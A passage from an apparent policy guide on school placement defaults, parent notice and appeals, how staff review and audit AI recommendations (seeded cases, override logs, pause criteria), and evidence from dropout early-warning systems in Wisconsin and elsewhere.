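An opt-out default helps children when the school is offering a chance but can harm them when it is imposing a burden, because some families don't reply. They may never see the letter, be unable to read it or assume that the school knows best. In Florida, gifted children whose families didn't reply stayed where they were. If a program adds 40 minutes of practice a day unless someone objects, children whose families don't reply lose recess.

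Suppose a school writes to two groups of 50 families, and 90% of the first group and 50% of the second reply. Every family that replies makes the right choice for their child. In each group, an advanced course would suit 40 children and a heavy practice plan would suit ten.

| What happens if the family is silent | Wrong outcomes among families who usually reply | Among families who often don't |
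|---|---|---|
| No place in the advanced course | 4 | 20 |
| A place in the advanced course | 1 | 5 |
| The heavy practice plan starts | 4 | 20 |
| The heavy practice plan doesn't start | 1 | 5 |

The right default cuts the total number of mistakes from 24 to 6, and the gap between the two groups from 16 to 4. The right default is the one that would suit most of the children the rule selects, after counting what they would lose. It may sometimes be a burden, such as intensive help for a child who can't read.

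Most advanced courses are partly a burden too, as the Cs and Ds in Wake County show. They suit an opt-out default only if a pupil can leave within the first few weeks without a penalty. The harm from repeating a year can last into adult life, so someone has to talk to the family, and the school shouldn't treat silence as consent or refusal.

### Settling the disagreement

The cases above suggest a procedure, though nobody has tested it as a whole. The school applies the same score or formula to every pupil, and teachers write down their own recommendations before they see the results. If the two differ, the pupil provisionally gets the higher of the two placements. The parents and the pupil then have a say.

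| Score | Teacher | Parent | What the school does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher course | Lower | Higher, or no reply | Gives the higher place unless the teacher has a specific reason that a colleague accepts |
| Higher course | Higher | Lower | Lets the parent decline after a conversation that includes the pupil |
| Higher course | Lower | Lower | Gives the lower place, records both reasons and offers the higher one again after a term |
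| Lower course | Higher | Higher, or no reply | Gives the higher place if the teacher can show work that supports it |
| Lower course | Lower | Higher | Offers a second assessment, on the same terms as for any other pupil |

A teacher who wants a pupil placed higher than the score suggests should also have to show evidence. Otherwise these places will tend to go to children whose parents ask for them.

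A reason for holding a pupil back should be a fact about that pupil that the score doesn't reflect and the school can't easily fix.

| Teacher's reason | Good enough? |
|---|---|
| He missed half the year and hasn't covered what the course builds on | Yes, with a plan to catch up and a date to look again |
| She had already seen the test questions | Yes, until she takes another version |
| His marks are only average | No, since screening in Florida found many able children with modest results |
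| Her parents can't help with homework | No, the school can provide the help |
| He isn't mature enough | Not until the teacher names something that other people could observe |

### Notice, explanation and appeal

Parents can object to a decision only if they hear about it in time. A proposed rule from the Texas Education Agency would require schools to publish their criteria before each school year and send written notice to the parents of pupils who qualify. A school could also write to every other family, since a parent whose child narrowly missed a place has more reason to ask questions. The dates below are suggestions.

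| When | What the school does |
|---|---|
| Before the school year | Publishes the rule, the cut-off and who chose it |
| Eight weeks before it sets the groups | Collects the teachers' recommendations, then compares them with the scores |
| Six weeks before | Writes to every family and talks to each pupil |
| Four weeks before | Phones the families who haven't replied, with an interpreter if they need one |
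| Two weeks before | Finishes second assessments and appeals |
| Six weeks into the course | Asks pupils how it is going, and lets them change course |

The letter should fit on one page, in a language the family reads. It should give the proposed course, the score and cut-off, the teacher's view if it differs, what homework each course involves, and which later courses each leads to. Parents also need to know how to accept or decline, and what will happen if they do nothing. If the school used a formula, the letter should name the factors that counted most for this child, so that parents have something to check, which they don't if it says only that "the algorithm recommended it". For example, a father who reads that his daughter's marks from last autumn counted most might mention that she was ill then.

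The pupil should hear about the placement from a teacher they know before the letter arrives, and should have a chance to visit the course. A child may have concerns that neither parent nor teacher has thought of, such as being the only girl in the advanced group.

Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear any appeal and be able to change the result. During the appeal, the pupil should keep any opportunity the school has already offered, and any new burden should not start. The pupil or any member of staff should be able to appeal, because some children have no adult at home who will. This procedure would add to any legal rights the family has.

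Appeals usually favour confident families, and so do second tests that parents have to request or pay for. A school can reduce this advantage by automatically retesting every pupil near the cut-off, for example those within three points on either side, and using the average of the two scores. A single MAP score is so imprecise that a pupil two points below the cut-off still has roughly a one-in-four chance of really being at or above it. The school should not give a private test more weight than its own.

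When an appeal uncovers a mistake, staff should check whether it affected other pupils. If one mother shows that the formula treated her son's missing marks as zeros, the school should correct the scores of every pupil with missing marks, including those whose parents did not appeal.

In the invented case, suppose the school sets a cut-off of 216 for next year's higher maths group and the girl scores 214. Her teacher recommends the higher group because she can now add fractions with different denominators, and he has her work on paper as evidence. Her father prefers the lower group because it has less homework. She takes the second test, as does everyone else near the cut-off, and the school provisionally places her in the higher group on the basis of her teacher's evidence.

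Her father can still decline the place in the higher group. Before he decides, he should hear which courses the lower group leads to and what his daughter wants, and the school should consider whether she could join the higher group with less homework. If he still says no, she starts in the lower group, and the school asks them both again after a term.

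## Running the review and checking that it works

The girl's teacher can judge her plan because he knows her, has seen her work on paper and is free to reject the plan. Someone who must review 120 recommendations by Friday may have none of these advantages. A school has to plan the reviewer's work as carefully as it chooses the software, then check whether the reviews catch mistakes and whether pupils are better off.

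### What a reviewer needs

| Need | In practice | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Ten minutes for a decision that is hard to reverse | The reviewer approves on sight |
| The evidence | The pupil's actual answers, with dates, as well as the score | Nobody notices that the errors came in a week of illness |
| Alternatives | Two other options, one of them to do nothing | The choice shrinks to yes or no |
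| Authority to refuse | A written promise that a reasoned refusal won't count against the reviewer | Accepting becomes the safe choice |
| Knowledge of the child | The reviewer teaches the pupil, or asks someone who does | The reviewer only rereads what the software has already used |

Refusing also has to be about as easy as approving. Tired reviewers will approve if approving takes one click and refusing takes a page of justification.

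*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that sets four conditions for effective oversight: the power to step in, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own attention, and the will to do the job properly. A school could meet the first two and still undermine reviewers' attention and motivation by scheduling reviews late on a Friday afternoon.

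### A time budget

Suppose a school's programs produce 120 recommendations a week. Reviewing them all at two minutes each takes four hours, and two minutes is barely enough to read a pupil's recent answers. If the school sends the reviewer only the 12 that would be hardest to reverse, spending ten minutes on each takes two hours and gives the reviewer time to look at the pupil's work and talk to a colleague.

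The other 108 take effect within limits a teacher has set, and some will be wrong. The reviewer could check six at random each week, at five minutes each, which brings the total to two and a half hours. If one in 20 is wrong, the chance of the sample including a wrong one is about one in four in any week and 97% over a 12-week term. The sample can therefore reveal a recurring fault, but it won't protect a particular pupil.

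Because small increases add up, the school should also send on any pupil whose total has passed a limit.

The number of early-warning flags should also be limited by the time staff have to follow them up. Marzano Research's *Recommendation 1 Summary WWC Practice Guide Preventing Dropout in Secondary Schools* (2025) advises districts to balance the need for early help against the staff effort it takes. In its examples, one district flags pupils whose attendance is 80% or less, while another flags everyone at 95% or less. The second list will be much longer. If staff have time to talk to 20 pupils a month, a list of 80 would leave 60 without a conversation that month.

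### Three months of reviewing an AI assistant

Even a manageable amount of review can become tedious. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students worked on exercises with an AI learning assistant. Alongside their teaching and marking, the tutors each read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. They read the conversations afterwards, so they couldn't stop a bad answer from reaching a student.

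The tutors disliked repeatedly reading similar conversations without seeing whether their comments changed anything. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. The tutors found the work meaningful when they expected a comment to improve the assistant for later students, or when they learned something they could use in their own teaching.

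In week nine the researchers changed the interface and, once, the assistant itself.

| Change | How it worked out |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Seven of the eight tutors valued the control, and the work became less monotonous |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community; tutors had already been sharing them privately |
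| Comments on the feedback they had written | Welcome, but too rare |
| A button to save a conversation for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Good for correcting a specific problem, but students couldn't reply |
| New instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' comments | The purpose became clearer, but tutors wanted to see changes continually |

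Seven tutors then felt more capable at the task, and the eighth felt the same. They still doubted whether their comments mattered. They had only about three weeks with the new interface, and the study didn't measure whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

The tutors also had no shared idea of what the assistant was supposed to do. One realised they had called something a problem in one conversation but not in another. Someone in charge has to decide whether, for instance, a hint that nearly gives away the answer counts as a mistake, because a better screen can't settle that. A school can easily deal with the other complaint by telling reviewers every month what changed because of their overrides.

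### Reviewers who redo the work

In the 2025 workshops by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 12 people with marking experience had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the results, then concluded that this was hopeless. They preferred to focus on answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, and students who had narrowly failed.

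When the participants designed their own screens, two of the four groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers. A reviewer would change the marks they disagreed with and press one button at the end. That suits practice work but would be a bad design for special-education placements, because a case nobody opened would look the same as one somebody had checked.

What reviewers look for also affects the outcome and how they feel about the work. One participant concentrated on answers with full marks and felt bad about lowering students' scores. Another looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly and found the task more satisfying. If every reviewer took the second approach, marks would drift upwards.

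Teachers met some of these problems in real classes. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 19 teachers in Washington State who tried an AI grading tool. In a typical assessment, the AI graded 92% of pupils' submitted work. On an assignment worth 10 points, it marked some pupils out of 10 and others out of 20. It also took off points for things that weren't in the marking scheme. Of the 13 teachers who answered a survey, 42% didn't find its written feedback useful, including 18% who found it incorrect or misleading. Others liked it as a first draft. A maths teacher said the tool saved time only if its comments matched what the teacher would have written.

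A science teacher asked pupils whether the AI could grade all their work, and they all said no. They wanted a teacher to see their jokes and emotions, though they liked the idea of checking a draft with the AI first. The teachers in this study were volunteers, and nobody counted the errors they missed.

### The override log

An override log records what the software advised, what staff did, why they did it and what happened later. These entries are invented.

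| Advised | Done | Reason | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes of extra maths a day for 12 weeks | 20 minutes a day for three weeks | The predicted gain was doubtful and she would miss music | By the end of term she could add fractions with different denominators |
| A lower reading group for a boy | He stayed in his group | Most of his errors came before he got glasses | Average for the group after six weeks |
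| Skip the unit on decimals | Accepted | Nothing to add | Three out of ten on a paper test in May |

The third entry is included because a log of rejected advice alone would miss every case in which staff accepted a wrong recommendation. Logging a random sample of accepted recommendations is enough.

The right fix depends on the teachers' reasons. If they keep supplying a missing fact, such as illness, the school should add it to the data. If they keep disputing the diagnosis, the vendor should explain it. If they keep deciding that the gain isn't worth the time, the school probably needs a lower limit for everyone.

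A log entry should take less than a minute to write. *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention* (Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman, 2021) reports that primary schools in Guatemala had to flag pupils at risk of dropping out, but flagged fewer than 5% of those who later did. One possible reason is that every flag created more paperwork for the person who raised it. The log should also leave out private details, so a note such as "absent for family reasons" is enough.

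A single later result proves little, since the boy with new glasses might have done just as well in the lower group. The log is more useful for finding patterns, such as six teachers rejecting the same kind of advice for the same reason.

### Why the override rate isn't enough

Schools and vendors may be tempted to reduce a log to a single percentage. The table uses invented figures for four schools that each review 1,000 recommendations.

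| School | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Wrong ones caught | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones that reach pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 (2%) | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 200 | 20 (2%) | 16 | 4 | 184 |
| C | 200 | 200 (20%) | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 20 | 200 (20%) | 15 | 185 | 5 |

The share of advice that reviewers override does not, on its own, show whether the review works. Schools A and B both override 2%, but A has good software and an attentive reviewer, while B has poor software and a reviewer who hardly looks at the advice. Schools C and D both override 20%, but the reviewer at D is mostly rejecting good advice. A high rate may not even mean that anyone found an error, since the tutors in the LearnLM trial changed about a quarter of the drafts, mostly for pacing and wording.

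A real school sees only the column of overrides. To estimate the others, it has to test the reviews.

### Seeded cases and blind second opinions

A seeded case is a made-up recommendation that the school adds to the review queue and already knows the right answer to. One might be based on answers that a pupil's brother typed, or count a week's absence as a week of errors. The school should include sound recommendations too, so that a reviewer can't do well by rejecting everything. Reviewers should know that seeded cases exist, and the school has to remove them before they affect a real pupil's record.

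If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. That is precise enough to distinguish an attentive reviewer from one who clicks through without checking, but not to rank two attentive reviewers. Schools should respond to a poor result by reducing the workload or making the screen clearer before they blame the reviewer.

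Seeded cases work only for clear mistakes. As the statistics tutors found, people can't reliably spot errors until someone has decided what counts as one. Because the pupil in the file is invented, the test also can't measure what a teacher adds by knowing the child.

Blind second opinions can check some of the same things with real pupils. A colleague who also teaches the pupil looks at the same work, without seeing the software's advice or the first reviewer's decision, and writes down what they would do. Thirty cases a term at ten minutes each take five hours. Suppose the first reviewer approved the software's advice in all 30 cases, and the colleague would have chosen something clearly different in six. The two should discuss those six, though they aren't necessarily mistakes. They may find that one of them knew something the other didn't, or that the school has never said what its reading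 groups are for.

### Wisconsin's early-warning system

A school can review every recommendation well and still help no one if nothing useful follows. Wisconsin's education department ran a dropout early-warning system from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil and their school to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk.

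Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. The system sorted pupils well. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and just under 70% at high risk.

The department advised schools to attend to the high-risk group first. To find out whether this helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the line between moderate and high risk. Those with the high-risk label were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time (95% interval −2 to +11.6), so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all. The estimate also applies only to pupils near the line, so it doesn't measure the effect of the whole system.

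The department didn't prescribe what schools should do about a high score. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it also didn't systematically collect data on what they did. Nobody can therefore tell whether the extra help was too weak or never came. Even a simple log of scores and schools' responses would have helped to show which.

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. They built one model from all the data and another from only facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local income. Each model flagged the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk.

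| How the model chose pupils | Share who graduated on time |
|---|---|
| Individual, school and district data | 61% |
| School and district data only | 68% |

If some kind of help raised any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it would produce five extra graduates per 100 pupils in either group. The simpler model would then do just as well with far less data on children. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was also "much more actionable", since a state can send money or training to a whole school. Five schools accounted for a tenth of Wisconsin's dropouts.

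This argument assumes that the help adds the same five points in both groups. If it enabled one in five of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so, it would produce about eight extra graduates per 100 in the first group and six in the second, and individual scores would have some value. Targeting schools also misses struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10% of pupils did not receive the school-based flag even though the fuller model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. The result also depends on how sharply Wisconsin's districts are divided by income, so it may not hold elsewhere.

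### Programmes that changed attendance

Other early-warning programmes have had clearer effects, mostly on attendance. In *Getting students on track for graduation*, Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 73 high schools in three Midwestern states to start using an early-warning system at once or wait a year. *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* reports a trial with 41 high schools that tested having a half-time member of staff watch the indicators and arrange help. In Oregon, the Institute of Education Sciences compared 65 districts that adopted an early-warning system with similar districts that spent the same funding on other programmes. Haimovich and colleagues ran a randomised trial in about 4,000 Guatemalan primary schools.

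| Where | What improved | What didn't clearly change |
|---|---|---|
| 73 Midwestern high schools | Chronic absence (10% v 14%) and failing a course (21% v 26%) | Suspensions, and earning enough credits |
| 41 high schools | Chronic absence | Average attendance, credits and course failure |
| Oregon districts | Chronic absence, by 3.9 percentage points | Discipline, credits and academic performance |
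| Guatemala | Dropout before secondary school, by 1.3 percentage points | (The trial's main outcome was dropout) |

Pupils count as chronically absent if they miss at least a tenth of school. The American studies mostly covered a year or two, which was too short to show whether more pupils graduated.

It isn't clear what made the difference in the Midwest. Schools with the system didn't review data more often or offer more kinds of help than the others. REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System* reports that only two schools put most of the programme into practice, and eight stopped using it within the year. Staff lacked time and had trouble getting data into the tool.

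The Guatemalan trial tested whether predicting which pupils would drop out added anything to training staff in how to respond. Some schools got a half-day of training on how to keep pupils in education. Others got the training plus a model's list of the pupils most at risk, and a third group also got reminders. Dropout fell by similar amounts in all three, so the list made no detectable difference. Teachers seem to have needed ideas about what to do more than they needed names. The programme cost less than $3 a pupil.

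*Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention* (Clausen, Stoddard and Hill, 2026) found that 39% of the schools in its survey of users didn't use any data to help pupils flagged as at risk of dropping out, though only about 35 people answered. Pupils were slightly more likely to graduate in schools that updated their data several times a year, but this may be because those schools were keener in other ways.

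### Comparing groups of pupils

A tool can improve the average result while helping some children and not others. Education Week describes a study of a large American district where an early-warning system improved attendance, but not for low-income pupils. *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a brief from CEEP, a policy centre at Indiana University, concludes that such a system may not be enough for disadvantaged pupils without efforts beyond the school.

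In Wisconsin, the system ranked pupils unfairly. Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, it gave white pupils a score of around 35% and other pupils around 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would reach the white pupils first, even though both groups needed help equally. Non-white pupils came later because their scores were more accurate, so a vendor that reports only accuracy for each group could present this as a good result.

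For each group of pupils, a school should compare how often the software recommends a heavy plan, how often staff override it, who then gets help, and how those pupils do afterwards. Overrides matter because staff may make more exceptions for confident families. A school with eight pupils learning English can't learn much from one year's data, so the district should pool the figures across schools.

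### What to track besides scores

A school can follow the costs of a tool without putting sensors on children.

| What to follow | A light way to do it |
|---|---|
| Attendance | Compare the register with last year's and with classes that don't use the tool |
| Sleep | Ask the child and a parent at the review meeting whether it has changed |
| Enjoyment | Put three anonymous questions to the whole class twice a term |
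| Time displaced | Compare the minutes the program recorded with the plan, and note what pupils missed |

The school needs to survey pupils before the tool arrives so that it can compare later answers with the first set. In a class of 25, a fall of 0.3 on a five-point scale could easily be chance, so it is a reason to talk to the class but not enough to conclude that anything has changed. An anonymous survey also can't identify the one child who has come to dread maths, so the teacher should talk to the pupils with the heaviest plans, starting with the quiet ones.

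Reviewing can become surveillance, particularly when staff read pupils' chats with an AI. The statistics course removed students' names, told them at the start that tutors would read the conversations, and let them keep their data out of the study. Schools could do the same for routine checks and let staff see a name only when a child may be in danger. Schools should also delete survey answers and notes about sleep at the end of the year.

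### When to pause or drop a tool

Before the school starts using the tool, it should write down what would make it stop and name someone who can stop the tool without asking the vendor. The thresholds here are suggestions.

| Result | What the school does |
|---|---|
| The software changes a pupil's course without the required approval, or exposes pupils' data | Stops it the same day |
| Pupils spend a quarter more time on it than planned for three weeks | Restores the limit, and pauses the tool if the limit doesn't hold |
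| Reviewers miss more than half of the seeded errors | Cuts their workload and retests; if that fails, staff make those decisions without the software |
| One group clearly gets more wrong recommendations than another | Pauses that use for everyone until the vendor has fixed it |
| Attendance or enjoyment falls more than in similar classes | Pauses the heaviest plans and asks pupils and parents why |
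| After a year there is no sign of better learning on paper tests, and no good trial elsewhere shows any | Drops it, unless it saves staff time at no cost to pupils |

The last row mentions trials elsewhere because one school can rarely measure a small gain. With 100 pupils using a program and 100 similar pupils without it, the margin of error is about 0.17 SD, even after adjusting for earlier scores. A real gain of 0.1 SD could appear as no gain or as 0.2 SD. A district with 30 schools could get a much better estimate by introducing the program first in a randomly chosen half of them.

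Wisconsin stopped its system without announcing a test of this kind. The state's Department of Public Instruction told districts that the scores would disappear from their dashboard on 12 October 2023 while it explored tools that better met schools' needs. In the meantime, schools were to rely on their own data. In the notice, the department didn't identify a result that had led to the pause or one that would end it.

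Stopping a program is easier if staff can still do the job themselves. The girl's teacher could go back to paper problems the next morning. In a school where a program has set the maths groups for three years, newer teachers may never have set groups themselves, so every year staff should do it for at least one year group without the program.
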